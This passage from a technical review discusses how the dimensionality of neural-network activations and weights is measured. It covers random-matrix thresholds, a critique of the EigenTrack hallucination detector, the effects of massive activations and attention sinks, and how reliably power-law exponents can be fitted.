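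The threshold is easy to misquote because some papers write it for the total variance ℓ and others for the excess variance θ = ℓ − 1. For the excess, it is √c, as Zhang and Wang state. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) defines θ as the excess but gives its threshold as 1 + √c, in units of the noise variance. It also treats this condition as equivalent to the true variance exceeding the noise edge, (1 + √c)², which confuses the true eigenvalue with the sample one. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) repeats the bound of 1 + √c for the excess. For 200 rows, the correct threshold for the total variance is 5.5. The two mistaken versions give 6.5 and 30.5, and the second would rule out the direction in the table even though it is visible.

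Testing both conventions on a known result shows which one a formula uses. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the squared cosine as (ω² − c)/(ω² + cω), where ω is the signal-to-noise ratio. Setting ω to the excess of 9 gives the correct value of 0.23, while setting it to the total of 10 gives 0.26.

### The Marchenko–Pastur edge as a test for language models

The spiked model suggests a tempting way to find signal in real activations, which is to compute their spectrum and treat every eigenvalue above the Marchenko–Pastur edge as signal. EigenTrack is a prominent example of this approach. It is designed to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and inputs unlike those the model was trained on. As the model generates text, EigenTrack stacks the activations of the most recent tokens, usually 25 to 50, and computes 22 features of their spectrum, including the leading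 eigenvalues, the gaps between them and the spectrum's distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network turns these features into a risk score.

Ettori and colleagues argue that the law is a suitable null model for such windows. Language models apply layer normalisation in every block, which centres each activation vector and rescales it to a standard length. They also argue that weight decay and the Adam optimiser keep the dimensions nearly uncorrelated, and that the layers are wide enough for large-matrix results to apply. They hypothesise that factual answers produce strong directions above the noise, while hallucination moves the spectrum closer to that of noise.

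Layer normalisation doesn't justify applying the law, which requires each coordinate to have the same variance across tokens and no correlation with the others. Normalisation averages over the coordinates of one token, not across tokens. If a model produced the same vector for every token, that vector could be perfectly normalised, but the activation matrix would have only one nonzero singular value. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in the experiments also use a variant of layer normalisation that rescales without centring.

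The rows and columns are also far from independent. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations, and EigenTrack places several layers side by side in each row. Each layer adds its output to a running total passed from layer to layer, so the columns for different layers share much of their information. In the GPT-2-sized model in *Through the Looking Glass*, three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of what it received.

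With short windows, even a weak correlation between tokens is enough to reject the null hypothesis of pure noise. For 30 tokens from a single layer with 4,096 dimensions, all 30 nonzero eigenvalues would lie between about 114 and 161 if the entries were pure noise. If every pair of tokens instead had a cosine similarity of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue would be about 530. A test against the Marchenko–Pastur law would therefore reject the null for almost any window of real text, whether the text was true or false.

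Zhang and Wang measured how badly the null fails in small image classifiers, not language models. Across 15 real activation matrices, the second-largest eigenvalue was between 5.3 and 73 times the edge implied by the average of the bulk. On synthetic data that satisfied the assumptions, the same procedure reproduced the edge to within 1%. They conclude that the threshold has no calibrated null on real activations. The excess variance a direction needs to stand out from the noise also depends on the shape of the noise. In their calculations, it is about half the largest noise variance if the noise is equal in all directions, but more than twice the largest if the noise eigenvalues follow a power law.

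*How Does Attention Help?* (2026), a random-matrix analysis of sequence models, finds that the bulk of the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law only in the limit of an infinite vocabulary. With a finite vocabulary, the noise variance differs across directions. A signal must then pass two thresholds, one to stand out in the true covariance and another to stand out in the sample covariance.

EigenTrack can still be a useful detector despite these problems. Its recurrent network learns from labelled examples which feature values accompany hallucination, so the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law only has to differ between outputs with and without hallucination. Its reported AUROC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) for detecting hallucination on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model is 0.89, against 0.87 for the best rival method. The incorrect threshold doesn't affect EigenTrack's score because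 it isn't one of the features.

The noise explanation is much less secure than the scores. Ettori and colleagues report that hallucinated sequences have higher entropy and lie closer to the law, as they predicted, but also that the sum of their leading eigenvalues is larger, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of strong directions. The labels are also a problem, because the researchers obtained hallucinations by pairing a passage with an unrelated question and factual answers by pairing it with its own question. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising that a question does not fit its passage, which is a difference in the input.

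Ettori's thesis also uses the edge to compress models. The procedure keeps only the directions with eigenvalues above the edge, then retrains the smaller network to imitate the previous one. BERT-base lost 81% of its parameters this way, while its average accuracy on three tasks rose by 1.8%. But the edge depends on the noise variance, which Ettori sets from a quantile of the observed eigenvalues, and the choice of quantile changes the trade-off between size and accuracy. The edge is therefore a tunable cutoff, and its success after retraining does not show that the discarded directions were noise.

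Even a correct noise test would be a poor guide to which directions are meaningful. Dhinagar and colleagues gave handwritten digits random coloured backgrounds and trained an image classifier on small subsets of them. Directions unrelated to the digits came to dominate the spectrum. The colours are a real, repeatable source of variance, so a noise test should flag them as signal, even though they don't help identify the digit. To count the meaningful directions, the researchers had to use the labels to measure how far the classes differed along each one. The same problem would arise in a language model if prompts differed in length or punctuation. Conversely, a direction with too little variance to exceed the noise edge may still affect what the model does.

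### Shuffling the columns

A less demanding reference comes from the data themselves. In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which compares the observed eigenvalues with those of random data of the same size. The version most useful here shuffles the n values in each column of the activation matrix independently of the other columns. This preserves every neuron's mean, variance and extreme values but destroys the correlations between neurons. After perhaps a hundred shuffles, one compares the largest observed eigenvalue with the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalues from the shuffled data, then does the same for the second largest and so on, stopping at the first observed eigenvalue that is below its percentile.

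Suppose 4,096 neurons are independent, but one has variance 40 and the others have variance 1. With 200 rows, the largest eigenvalue would be about 61, twice the Marchenko–Pastur edge, and someone relying on that edge would report a signal direction. The shuffled data would have the same large eigenvalue, so parallel analysis would correctly find no shared structure.

The result therefore also depends on the choice of axes. A feature counts as structure if it is spread over many neurons but not if it is confined to one, even though rotating the data from one case to the other leaves the spectrum unchanged.

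A strong direction can also make a weaker one fail the shuffle test. Suppose the layer with 200 rows again has noise variance 1 and a visible direction of variance 10, and we add a very strong direction that is spread evenly over all the neurons and doubles each neuron's variance. Shuffling turns this extra variance into noise, so the largest shuffled eigenvalues rise from about 30.5 to 61. The weaker direction's eigenvalue is still 32.8, so it now fails the test. The usual remedy is to remove each strong direction once it passes and repeat the shuffle on what remains.

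Shuffling a column of token data destroys the order of the text, so the shuffled rows are independent even if the original ones were not. In the set of 31,000 tokens equivalent to only about 3,200 independent rows, with d = 1,024, the largest eigenvalue of pure noise would be near 2.5. After shuffling, it would be about 1.4, so many noise directions would be mistaken for signal. If the texts have equal length, it is better to shuffle whole texts separately within each column, keeping the tokens of each text in order. This preserves the correlations along the text and removes only the relationships between neurons.

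## How do extreme activations change the measured dimension?

The formula for sampling bias assumed that all rows of the activation matrix have about the same length, which is far from true in many language models. One token in a text can have an activation vector hundreds of times longer than the others. A few such rows are enough to push the PR and the entropy effective rank close to 1, however varied the remaining rows are.

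### Three meanings of "heavy tails"

Researchers often use "heavy tails" to describe extreme activations, but the phrase can mean three different things. A few coordinates may be huge, as when one neuron has values in the hundreds while the others stay near 1. A few rows may be huge, so that some tokens have far longer vectors than the rest. Or the eigenvalues may fall slowly with rank, so that many low-variance directions together hold a lot of the variance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the phrase in this third sense when it explains why the entropy effective rank and the PR can disagree. Slow decay raises the measured dimension, whereas huge coordinates and rows usually lower it, so readers can't tell from "heavy-tailed activations" alone whether the dimension will rise or fall.

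Huge coordinates and huge rows often occur together, because a few huge values are enough to make a vector long. The remedy depends on how many tokens have them. If a neuron has the value 500 on every token, it shifts all the points equally without adding variance, and centring removes the shift. If it has the value 500 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the others, centring subtracts only 5. The neuron's variance is then about 2,475, which could easily exceed that of all the other neurons combined.

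### A ceiling set by row lengths

For uncentred data, the PR is (tr S)²/tr S². As in the derivation of the sampling bias, tr S is the average squared length of the rows, and tr S² is the average squared dot product over all pairs of rows, including each row with itself. Every term in the second average is a square, so leaving out the pairs of different rows can only make it smaller. What remains is the sum of the fourth powers of the row lengths, and therefore

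$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} S)^2}{\operatorname{tr} S^2} \le \frac{\left(\sum_i \|x_i\|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \|x_i\|^4}$$

This bound holds exactly for any data. The right-hand side is the participation ratio of the squared row lengths, which is n if all rows are equally long and much less if a few rows are far longer than the rest. The same bound holds for centred data, with the lengths measured after centring.

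Suppose a matrix has 990 rows of length 1 and 10 rows of length 30. The squared lengths sum to 990 + 9,000 = 9,990 and the fourth powers sum to 8,100,990, so the PR cannot exceed 9,990²/8,100,990, or about 12.3. This limit holds even if the 990 shorter rows are all orthogonal to one another and would have a PR of 990 on their own.

Whether more data would help depends on where the long rows point. Suppose that they are as varied as the short ones and that the true PR is 200. The low estimate is then a sampling error. Repeating the derivation of the bias without assuming equal lengths gives

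$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{\kappa}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^4}{\left(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\right)^2}$$

When all rows have equal length, κ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Here κ is about 81, so 1,000 rows give the same bias as 12 rows of equal length, and the naive estimate is about 11.6. Keeping the error below 5% would take around 310,000 rows, compared with 3,800 if they had equal length.

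If the ten long rows all point the same way, the PR is at most 1.23. Sampling more rows would not raise it, because the PR of the whole population is just as low. The estimate is accurate, but it mostly reflects the long rows, which are only 1% of the total.

Long rows also make estimates from small samples unstable. If 1% of all rows have length 30, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. If the ordinary rows have a PR of 200, a sample without a long row gives an estimate of about 67, while a sample with one gives no more than 1.23. Bootstrapping a sample without a long row wouldn't reveal the problem, since it only redraws rows already in the sample.

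### One direction with 99.5% of the variance

Wang measured the effect in Qwen3-0.6B as released, before any fine-tuning. The normalised columns show the results after scaling every token's vector to the same length.

| | Layer 14, raw | Layer 14, normalised | Last layer, raw | Last layer, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue's share | 99.5% | 5.8% | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| Entropy effective rank | 1.06 | 309 | 193 | 192 |
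| RankMe (uncentred) | 120 | 718 | 771 | 765 |
| RankMe (centred) | 121 | 782 | 823 | 818 |

At layer 14, halfway through the network, a single direction holds 99.5% of the variance. The entropy effective rank must then lie between 1.03, if the remaining 0.5% is all in one direction, and 1.07, if it is spread evenly over the other 1,023. We therefore learn almost nothing about the rest of the spectrum from a value of 1.06. If training halved or doubled the number of directions that ordinary tokens use, the effective rank would barely change. The PR is even closer to its minimum, at about 1.01. RankMe keeps a usable range because it uses the square roots of the variances, so a direction with 10,000 times the variance of another counts only 100 times as much.

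Normalising the tokens raises the effective rank at layer 14 from 1.06 to 309. On raw activations, the middle of the network looks far more compressed than the end. After normalisation, the middle has a higher effective rank than the end, though RankMe is still slightly higher at the last layer.

Normalisation changes almost nothing at the last layer. Wang records these activations after the model's own final normalisation step, which has already given the tokens similar lengths. Activations recorded just before that step could behave quite differently, so researchers reporting results for "the last layer" need to specify which activations they used.

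Even rare outliers can have this effect. If only the first token of each of Wang's texts were extreme, those tokens would account for 99.5% of the variance if their vectors were about 155 times as long as a typical one.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Such outliers usually appear on the first token. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations, which are individual values a thousand to a million times larger than is typical. They occur in a few fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token or on delimiters, and are linked to attention sinks. Each attention head distributes a fixed total of attention over the current token and those before it, even when none of them holds useful information. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output.

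*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how extreme activations lead to attention sinks in the Llama and Qwen families. The extreme values keep nearly fixed ratios to each other across prompts. Before attention, the model normalises each vector, which shrinks the ordinary coordinates to almost zero and leaves a sparse vector that is nearly the same for every text and that attention heads can easily detect. Because the ratios are nearly fixed, the long rows from different texts also point in nearly the same direction, so they behave like the aligned rows in the example, with a PR near 1.

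Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect massive activations to a third phenomenon. Earlier work had found that the entropy of the spectrum drops sharply in the middle layers of language models and recovers near the end. They prove that a single long row is enough to cause the drop. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The largest squared singular value is the maximum, over all directions, of the summed squared projections of the rows. Choosing the first token's own direction gives

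$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

With c = M/R, the leading direction's share of the total is at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1), and the entropy is at most

$$H \le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

where r is the rank of the matrix. For a text of 101 tokens whose first token is 100 times as long as the others, c is 100. Even with α = 0, p is 0.99 and the effective rank, exp(H), cannot exceed 1.11.

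The measurements fit this account well. Across six models and 7,500 maths problems, changes in the first token's length from layer to layer had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also intervened in Llama 3 8B by removing the output of the first layer's feed-forward network, which writes the massive activation, for the first token only. The normalised entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Some other models build the massive activation in several stages, and eliminating the drop in entropy required removing every stage. The link to attention sinks is looser, because in some models the sinks survived even though the entropy recovered.

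The entropy recovers in the later layers for a similar reason. From about halfway through the network, the other tokens' vectors grow longer, and the ratio of the length of the first token's vector to theirs falls from over 1,000 to under 10. The entropy can therefore fall sharply and then recover across the layers even if the other tokens' vectors stay equally varied.

The valley is harder to interpret, because the value for the whole matrix can be low even if ordinary tokens are not compressed at all. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as a stage in which the model compresses information about the text, and *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) likewise describes a drop to near zero in a standard model as a collapse of the token representations into a low-rank subspace. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that αR is small compared with M and that the bounds are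 nearly as tight without α, so the length of one row accounts for almost the entire drop. Wang's normalised effective rank of 309 also suggests that ordinary tokens remain spread out at mid-depth.

A simple check would be to delete the first row from the recorded matrix and recompute the entropy. The intervention on Llama cannot replace this check because it changes the model's later computation, including the other tokens' attention patterns.

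Newer architectures are unlikely to solve the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each attention head a built-in way to attend to nothing, yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations in them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether models develop these outliers because one set of activations has to serve too many purposes. When models with 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected channel for their answer, the first-token outlier reappeared there.

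### Why results differ by model, layer and token

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) surveyed 25 models and counted the principal components needed to explain fixed shares of the variance. The table shows the number needed for 90% at three depths in six of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
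| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

The size of their largest activations explains why the models fall into two groups. Activations reach about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B but never exceed about 40 in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found very large activations in Llama 3 8B from its earliest layers, so the low values here don't show that the model lacks them.

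The choice of tokens probably explains the contradiction. Li and Subramani recorded activations only for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama's tokeniser puts a start marker before each text, and this marker takes the massive activation but is never recorded. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 add no marker by default, so the first word of a sentence can take the massive activation and enter the sample. A few such words are enough to change the measured dimension, since 1% of the rows in the worked example held 90% of the total squared length.

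Li and Subramani's results are further evidence that a threshold rank of 1 does not imply lost information. They trained a linear classifier to identify each word's dictionary form from thousands of options. Halfway through Pythia 6.9B, where one component accounts for 90% of the variance, the classifier was 87% accurate. In Llama, where reaching 90% takes about 2,000 components, it was 80% accurate. The information that separates the words in Pythia must therefore lie mostly in the remaining 10% of the variance.

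Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, tested whether outliers distort their measurements. They compared eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families at the last layer, using 2,048 centred token vectors from each. On average, the neuron with the most variance accounted for 9% of the total variance and the top five for 19%, though the top five's share ranged from 4% to 31%. When they clipped these five neurons' activations to within three standard deviations of their means and recomputed the PR and the entropy effective rank, the ranking of the eight models didn't change on either measure.

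This agrees with Wang's finding that normalisation hardly matters at the last layer, but it doesn't carry over to the middle layers. There, Chakraborty and colleagues found both measures at their minimum in all eight models, including Llama. They pooled every token instead of selecting words, so their sample included the first tokens. They interpreted the minimum as a stage where the model distils its input into compact signals, but the massive activations alone could produce it, and the clipping test didn't cover those layers. Extreme activations can affect the last layer too. In GPT-2 Small, Li and Subramani needed only three components there to reach 90% of the variance.

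Models also differ in where and how they produce the imbalance. It appears at layer 5 in Pythia 410M but in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, so the same layer number can fall before the imbalance appears in one model and after it appears in another. Gemma 7B starts with a long first-token vector and creates the imbalance by shortening the other tokens' vectors.

Text length also affects the uncentred PR. If the first token's activation has 30 times the norm of the others and the ordinary tokens have a PR of 200, the uncentred PR is about 1.2 for texts of 100 tokens and 4.4 for texts of 1,000. A researcher who switched to longer texts could report that the dimension had more than tripled, even though the model had not changed.

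### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token from the recorded matrix, which loses very little information. In a decoder-only model, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's activation is the same for every text that begins with it. Dropping it could hide a change in the massive activation itself, which could affect attention throughout the network, so it makes sense to track the length of the first token's activation separately. Recording only the last token of each text also avoids the first token, but massive activations can occur on delimiters too, so prompts that end in different punctuation might still give rows of very different lengths. A quick check is to compute the bound on the PR for the remaining rows. If it is far below the number of those rows, a few long rows still dominate.

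Normalising every row stops long vectors from dominating the spectrum, wherever they occur. A good argument for doing this is that each block of a typical language model normalises its input before processing it. But normalising also discards any information in the lengths. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) than rare ones. Normalising the embeddings would remove this difference and give frequent tokens more influence over the spectrum. At any layer, normalisation would also hide the effect of fine-tuning that lengthened some token vectors without changing their direction.

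Correlation scaling divides each neuron by its standard deviation, giving all neurons equal variance. This stops a few huge coordinates from dominating, but Wang rejects it because differences in variance between neurons are part of what a spectral measure should capture. If training almost silenced half the neurons, the scaling would amplify their remaining fluctuations to match those of the other neurons and could hide the change. The scaling also does not help with rows that are long in every coordinate, because they stay just as long relative to the other rows.

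Outliers inflate the standard deviation, so clipping at a fixed number of standard deviations can leave them large. Suppose the ten long rows in the worked example all lie along one coordinate. The coordinate's standard deviation is then about 3, so clipping at three standard deviations shortens these rows only from 30 to about 9.3. The coordinate still holds 46% of the variance, and the PR still cannot exceed 4.7. If the long rows make up 10% of the sample or more, as first tokens do in texts of ten tokens or fewer, this rule clips nothing. A limit based on the median and the typical distance from it would avoid this problem.

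Clipping may also remove variance that matters to the model, though the evidence is mixed. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) finds that the directions with the most variance in a language model appear to be the massive coordinates, which in that model hold nearly constant values on every token. Setting these coordinates to zero breaks the model, but removing only their variation around the mean does no harm. In that case, clipping loses little of importance, because the model hardly needs the variation in the direction that dominates the PR.

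*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier findings that suppressing massive activations doesn't harm every model, and that outlier coordinates in the last layer add a constant push towards frequent tokens. Centring removes this constant from the spectrum, so a centred measure would not detect a fine-tune that only strengthened the push. Comparing the mean activations before and after training would reveal the change.

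For most comparisons between models, a sensible default is to drop the first token and compute each measure with and without row normalisation. If a measure rises in one version and falls in the other, the row lengths have probably changed, and it is better to report the lengths directly. Clipping needs extra care because a limit computed separately for each model can remove more variance from one than from the other and create a difference that wasn't there.

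## Can a power-law exponent be read from a finite spectrum?

A single huge direction can push the PR close to 1, but it barely affects how quickly the remaining eigenvalues fall with rank. The power-law exponent describes that fall, so it is less sensitive to extreme activations than the PR. But the exponent only summarises a spectrum that follows a power law, which is hard to establish because finite samples distort true power laws and other curves can look like them.

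### Two exponents, often both called α

The exponent α defined earlier is a rank exponent. If λ_i = C·i^(−α), a log-log plot of the eigenvalues against their rank is a straight line of slope −α. Agrawal and colleagues introduced α-ReQ in 2022, a measure that fits this power law to a network's activations (*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, 2026). Li and colleagues use α-ReQ alongside the effective rank for language models.

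Research on weight matrices uses a different exponent, usually also written α, which describes a histogram of the eigenvalues. To keep them apart, let β be the density exponent, defined by ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−β). The two are linked because an eigenvalue's rank is the number of eigenvalues at least as large as it. Solving the power law for i gives that number, and differentiating it gives the density:

$$N(\ge\lambda) = \left(\frac{C}{\lambda}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \rho(\lambda) = -\frac{dN}{d\lambda} \propto \lambda^{-(1+1/\alpha)}, \qquad \beta = 1+\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

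*A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) converts a density exponent of 7/4 from an earlier theory of brain activity into a rank exponent of 4/3. A steeper spectrum has a higher rank exponent α but a lower density exponent β. In 1,024 dimensions, an exponent of 2 gives a participation ratio (PR) of 34 if it is a density exponent and 2.5 if it is a rank exponent.

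### Small errors in α are large errors in dimension

For an exact power law, the constant C cancels and the PR depends only on α and d:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d} i^{-\alpha}\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} i^{-2\alpha}}$$

| Rank exponent α | Density exponent β | PR, d = 1,024 | PR, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 521 | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 60 | 98 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 34 | 48 |
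| 1.1 | 1.91 | 21 | 26 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Above α = 1, both sums converge, so the PR approaches a limit as d grows. The limit is about 5.7 for α = 1.5 and exactly 2.5 for α = 2. At α = 1, the numerator grows with the logarithm of d. Li and colleagues note that α, unlike the effective rank, does not depend on a model's width. Two models with the same α but different widths can therefore have different PRs.

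Near α = 1, where many published values lie, an error of 0.1 in α changes the PR by 39% to 73% in 1,024 dimensions. If a paper reports α = 1.0 before training and 1.1 after, the difference could therefore come from a large compression or from a small fitting error.

### How sampling bends the line

Suppose the true spectrum is an exact power law with α = 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher has 1,000 independent rows. Directions with less variance add accidental correlations to a given direction and raise its sample eigenvalue, as noise did for a spike, while directions with more variance lower it. For ranks well below n, the average effect is roughly

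$$\hat\lambda_i \approx \lambda_i\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\right) \approx \lambda_i\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\ln\frac{d-i}{i}\right)$$

The sample eigenvalue is about 6% too high at rank 10 and about a third too high at rank 100. The approximation behind these two estimates fails at higher ranks, where we need to solve the full random-matrix equation. That equation gives a sample eigenvalue more than 50% too high at rank 400. The sample spectrum then turns down sharply, drops below the true spectrum before rank 1,000, and is zero from rank 1,000 on.

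A line through ranks 10 to 400 would have a slope of about 0.90, and a line through ranks 725 to 935 would have a slope of about 2.4, although the true slope is 1 everywhere. With 10,000 rows, the slope over ranks 10 to 400 would be about 0.98. Two models with identical true spectra could therefore appear to have different exponents because one sample had fewer independent rows.

Computing the PR directly works better in this example. The naive PR from 1,000 rows is about 46, close to the true value of 48, while the fitted exponent of 0.90 implies a PR of 98. The fit is much less accurate because it relies on small eigenvalues, which sampling distorts most, whereas the PR depends mainly on large ones. At α = 1, the ten largest eigenvalues contribute 94% of the sum of squares in the PR's denominator, and a fit that starts at rank 11 excludes all of them.

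Noise that adds the same amount to every eigenvalue also flattens the line. Noise and sampling may together make the middle of a measured spectrum too shallow, while its end is too steep.

### Straight lines without a power law

Almost any smooth, decreasing curve looks fairly straight on logarithmic axes over a short enough range. For example, the spectrum λ_i = exp(−1.35·i^(1/4)) is not a power law, and its local slope rises steadily from 0.6 at rank 10 to 1.6 at rank 500. But a straight line fitted between these ranks, using points evenly spaced in log rank, has a slope of 1.0 and an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), so a researcher could easily report a clean power law with α = 1.

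The fitted exponent also depends on how the ranks are weighted. Half of the ranks between 10 and 500 lie above 255, but they take up only a sixth of the logarithmic axis. Ordinary regression weights each rank equally, so the fit mostly follows the tail and gives an exponent of 1.14 for the same spectrum. Pachitariu and colleagues reduce this effect by giving higher ranks less weight.

A high R² is therefore weak evidence for a power law. A plot of the local slope against rank is more informative, as is a comparison of separate fits to the lower and upper halves of the range. If the slope drifts, the value of a single fitted exponent depends mostly on the choice of fitting range.

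### The visual cortex

Neuroscientists have debated this question about the mouse brain. In 2019 Stringer and colleagues showed mice about 2,800 natural images, each twice, and recorded some 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. They argued that an efficient code should spread its variance evenly, but that if the eigenvalues fall more slowly than 1/i, the code is not smooth and very similar images can produce widely different responses. An exponent of 1 would be the best compromise between efficiency and smoothness, and they estimated an exponent close to 1.

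Repeating each image let them separate the response to the image from noise, which differs between repeats. Their method, cross-validated PCA, finds principal directions in the noisy responses and then measures how much variance along each direction recurs across repeats. They estimated the exponent by fitting a line to ranks 11 to 500.

*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) showed that this removes only part of the problem. Noise no longer adds to the measured variance, but it still tilts the directions along which the method measures variance. In simulations with a known exponent, the method underestimated the exponent, and the error was larger when the signal and noise had unrelated directions.

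Their alternative is to estimate the spectrum's moments (the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on) instead of individual eigenvalues. They compute unbiased estimates of these moments, then look for a curve that matches them. A broken power law matched, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and 1.2 for the rest, but no single power law did. In one recording, forcing a single power law onto the same moments gave an exponent of 0.90, lower than both the original method's 0.96 and the tail's true steepness.

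This correction raised one measure of dimension and lowered another. Compared with a power law of exponent 1, the PR was 1.68 times higher, because the variances of the ten leading directions were more equal. But the threshold rank, here the number of directions needed for 75% of the variance, fell from 902 to 357, because the tail was steeper. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the representation as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested, which is true of the threshold rank but not of the preprint's PR.

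*Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* confirms the bias in cross-validated PCA and finds the moment method most accurate when the true spectrum has the form the method assumes. In a more realistic simulation, the moment method recovered the exponent poorly, possibly because the assumed form was wrong. Allowing a break in the curve helps but can make the estimates less stable.

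Other recordings do support a power law. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds one in brain scans over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, using only variance that generalises to held-out data. A range that wide is much harder to explain by a curve that only resembles a power law over a short stretch. But Pachitariu and colleagues, including Stringer, now estimate an exponent of 0.7 to 0.85 for spontaneous cortical activity in mice sitting in darkness, where earlier work had found 1 to 1.2. They attribute the higher values partly to an estimator with a large upward bias. They also show that networks with random connections can produce power laws, with exponents from about 2/3 to 1.25 depending on how symmetric the connections are. A power law alone is therefore not evidence that a network has learned an efficient code.

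The value of 1 also became a target in machine learning. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) cites the mouse result and reports that, under mild conditions, vision networks with α closer to 1 generalise better. Garrido and colleagues found no such trend in their models, though α-ReQ still helped them choose training settings. They also found that the power law fitted healthy representations well but failed on collapsed ones. This is a serious drawback for monitoring collapse, because the exponent loses its meaning when collapse occurs.

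### Exponents of weight matrices

Anyone with a copy of a model can compute the exact eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a layer's weight matrix, without sampling any prompts. But a 4,096-by-1,000 matrix has only 1,000 eigenvalues, and the power law usually describes only the largest of them.

The standard estimator does not draw a line on a plot. It takes the k eigenvalues above a cut-off λ_min and computes

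$$\hat\beta = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_j/\lambda_{\min})}$$

The usual cut-off is the one for which the fitted curve lies closest to the observed distribution.

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this estimator on random matrices. They drew the entries from a distribution whose tail falls as x^(−1−μ), so a smaller μ means more extreme entries. For an infinite matrix with μ below 4, theory gives β = 1 + μ/2. In matrices with 1,000 eigenvalues, the estimates followed the theory for μ below 2 and deviated substantially between 2 and 4. Above 4, the infinite matrix has no power-law tail, and the estimator gave no reliable result.

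The deviations matter for real networks. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the fitted β was 3.02. The formula for infinite matrices gives a μ of about 4, but Martin and Mahoney put μ at 2.5 or less after allowing for finite size. Trained weights are also not independent random draws, and Martin and Mahoney note that a heavy-tailed spectrum needn't come from heavy-tailed entries. The random matrices model the correlations that training creates, so even a correct μ describes those correlations only indirectly.

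The best argument for using these exponents is that they predict performance. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019) examined more than 50 pretrained image models. Fitted values of β nearly all lay between 2 and 5, and a weighted average across layers correlated well with test accuracy within families of similar models. However, the average weighted each layer's exponent by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue, so it combined the shape of the spectrum with its scale. A simpler measure based only on the magnitude of the model's weights also correlated well with accuracy, though somewhat less so.

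Later work tested the exponent on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) kept training past that point, saw test accuracy fall again, and presented the exponent as an early sign of the collapse. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) report results for a small network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The average β was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. β fell at each stage, but test accuracy peaked at 2.9, while the underlying theory puts the ideal value at 2. One layer ended at 0.9 ± 0.4, and no rank exponent α corresponds to a β of 0.9, because 1 + 1/α is always above 1.

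In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the exponent rose during the collapse instead of falling. Almost the whole spectrum in that model was heavy-tailed, which made the tail hard to fit reliably. Prakash and Martin warn that the fit is very sensitive to λ_min and treat the exponent as a secondary signal. The direction of a change in β is not enough to tell whether a model is improving or overfitting.

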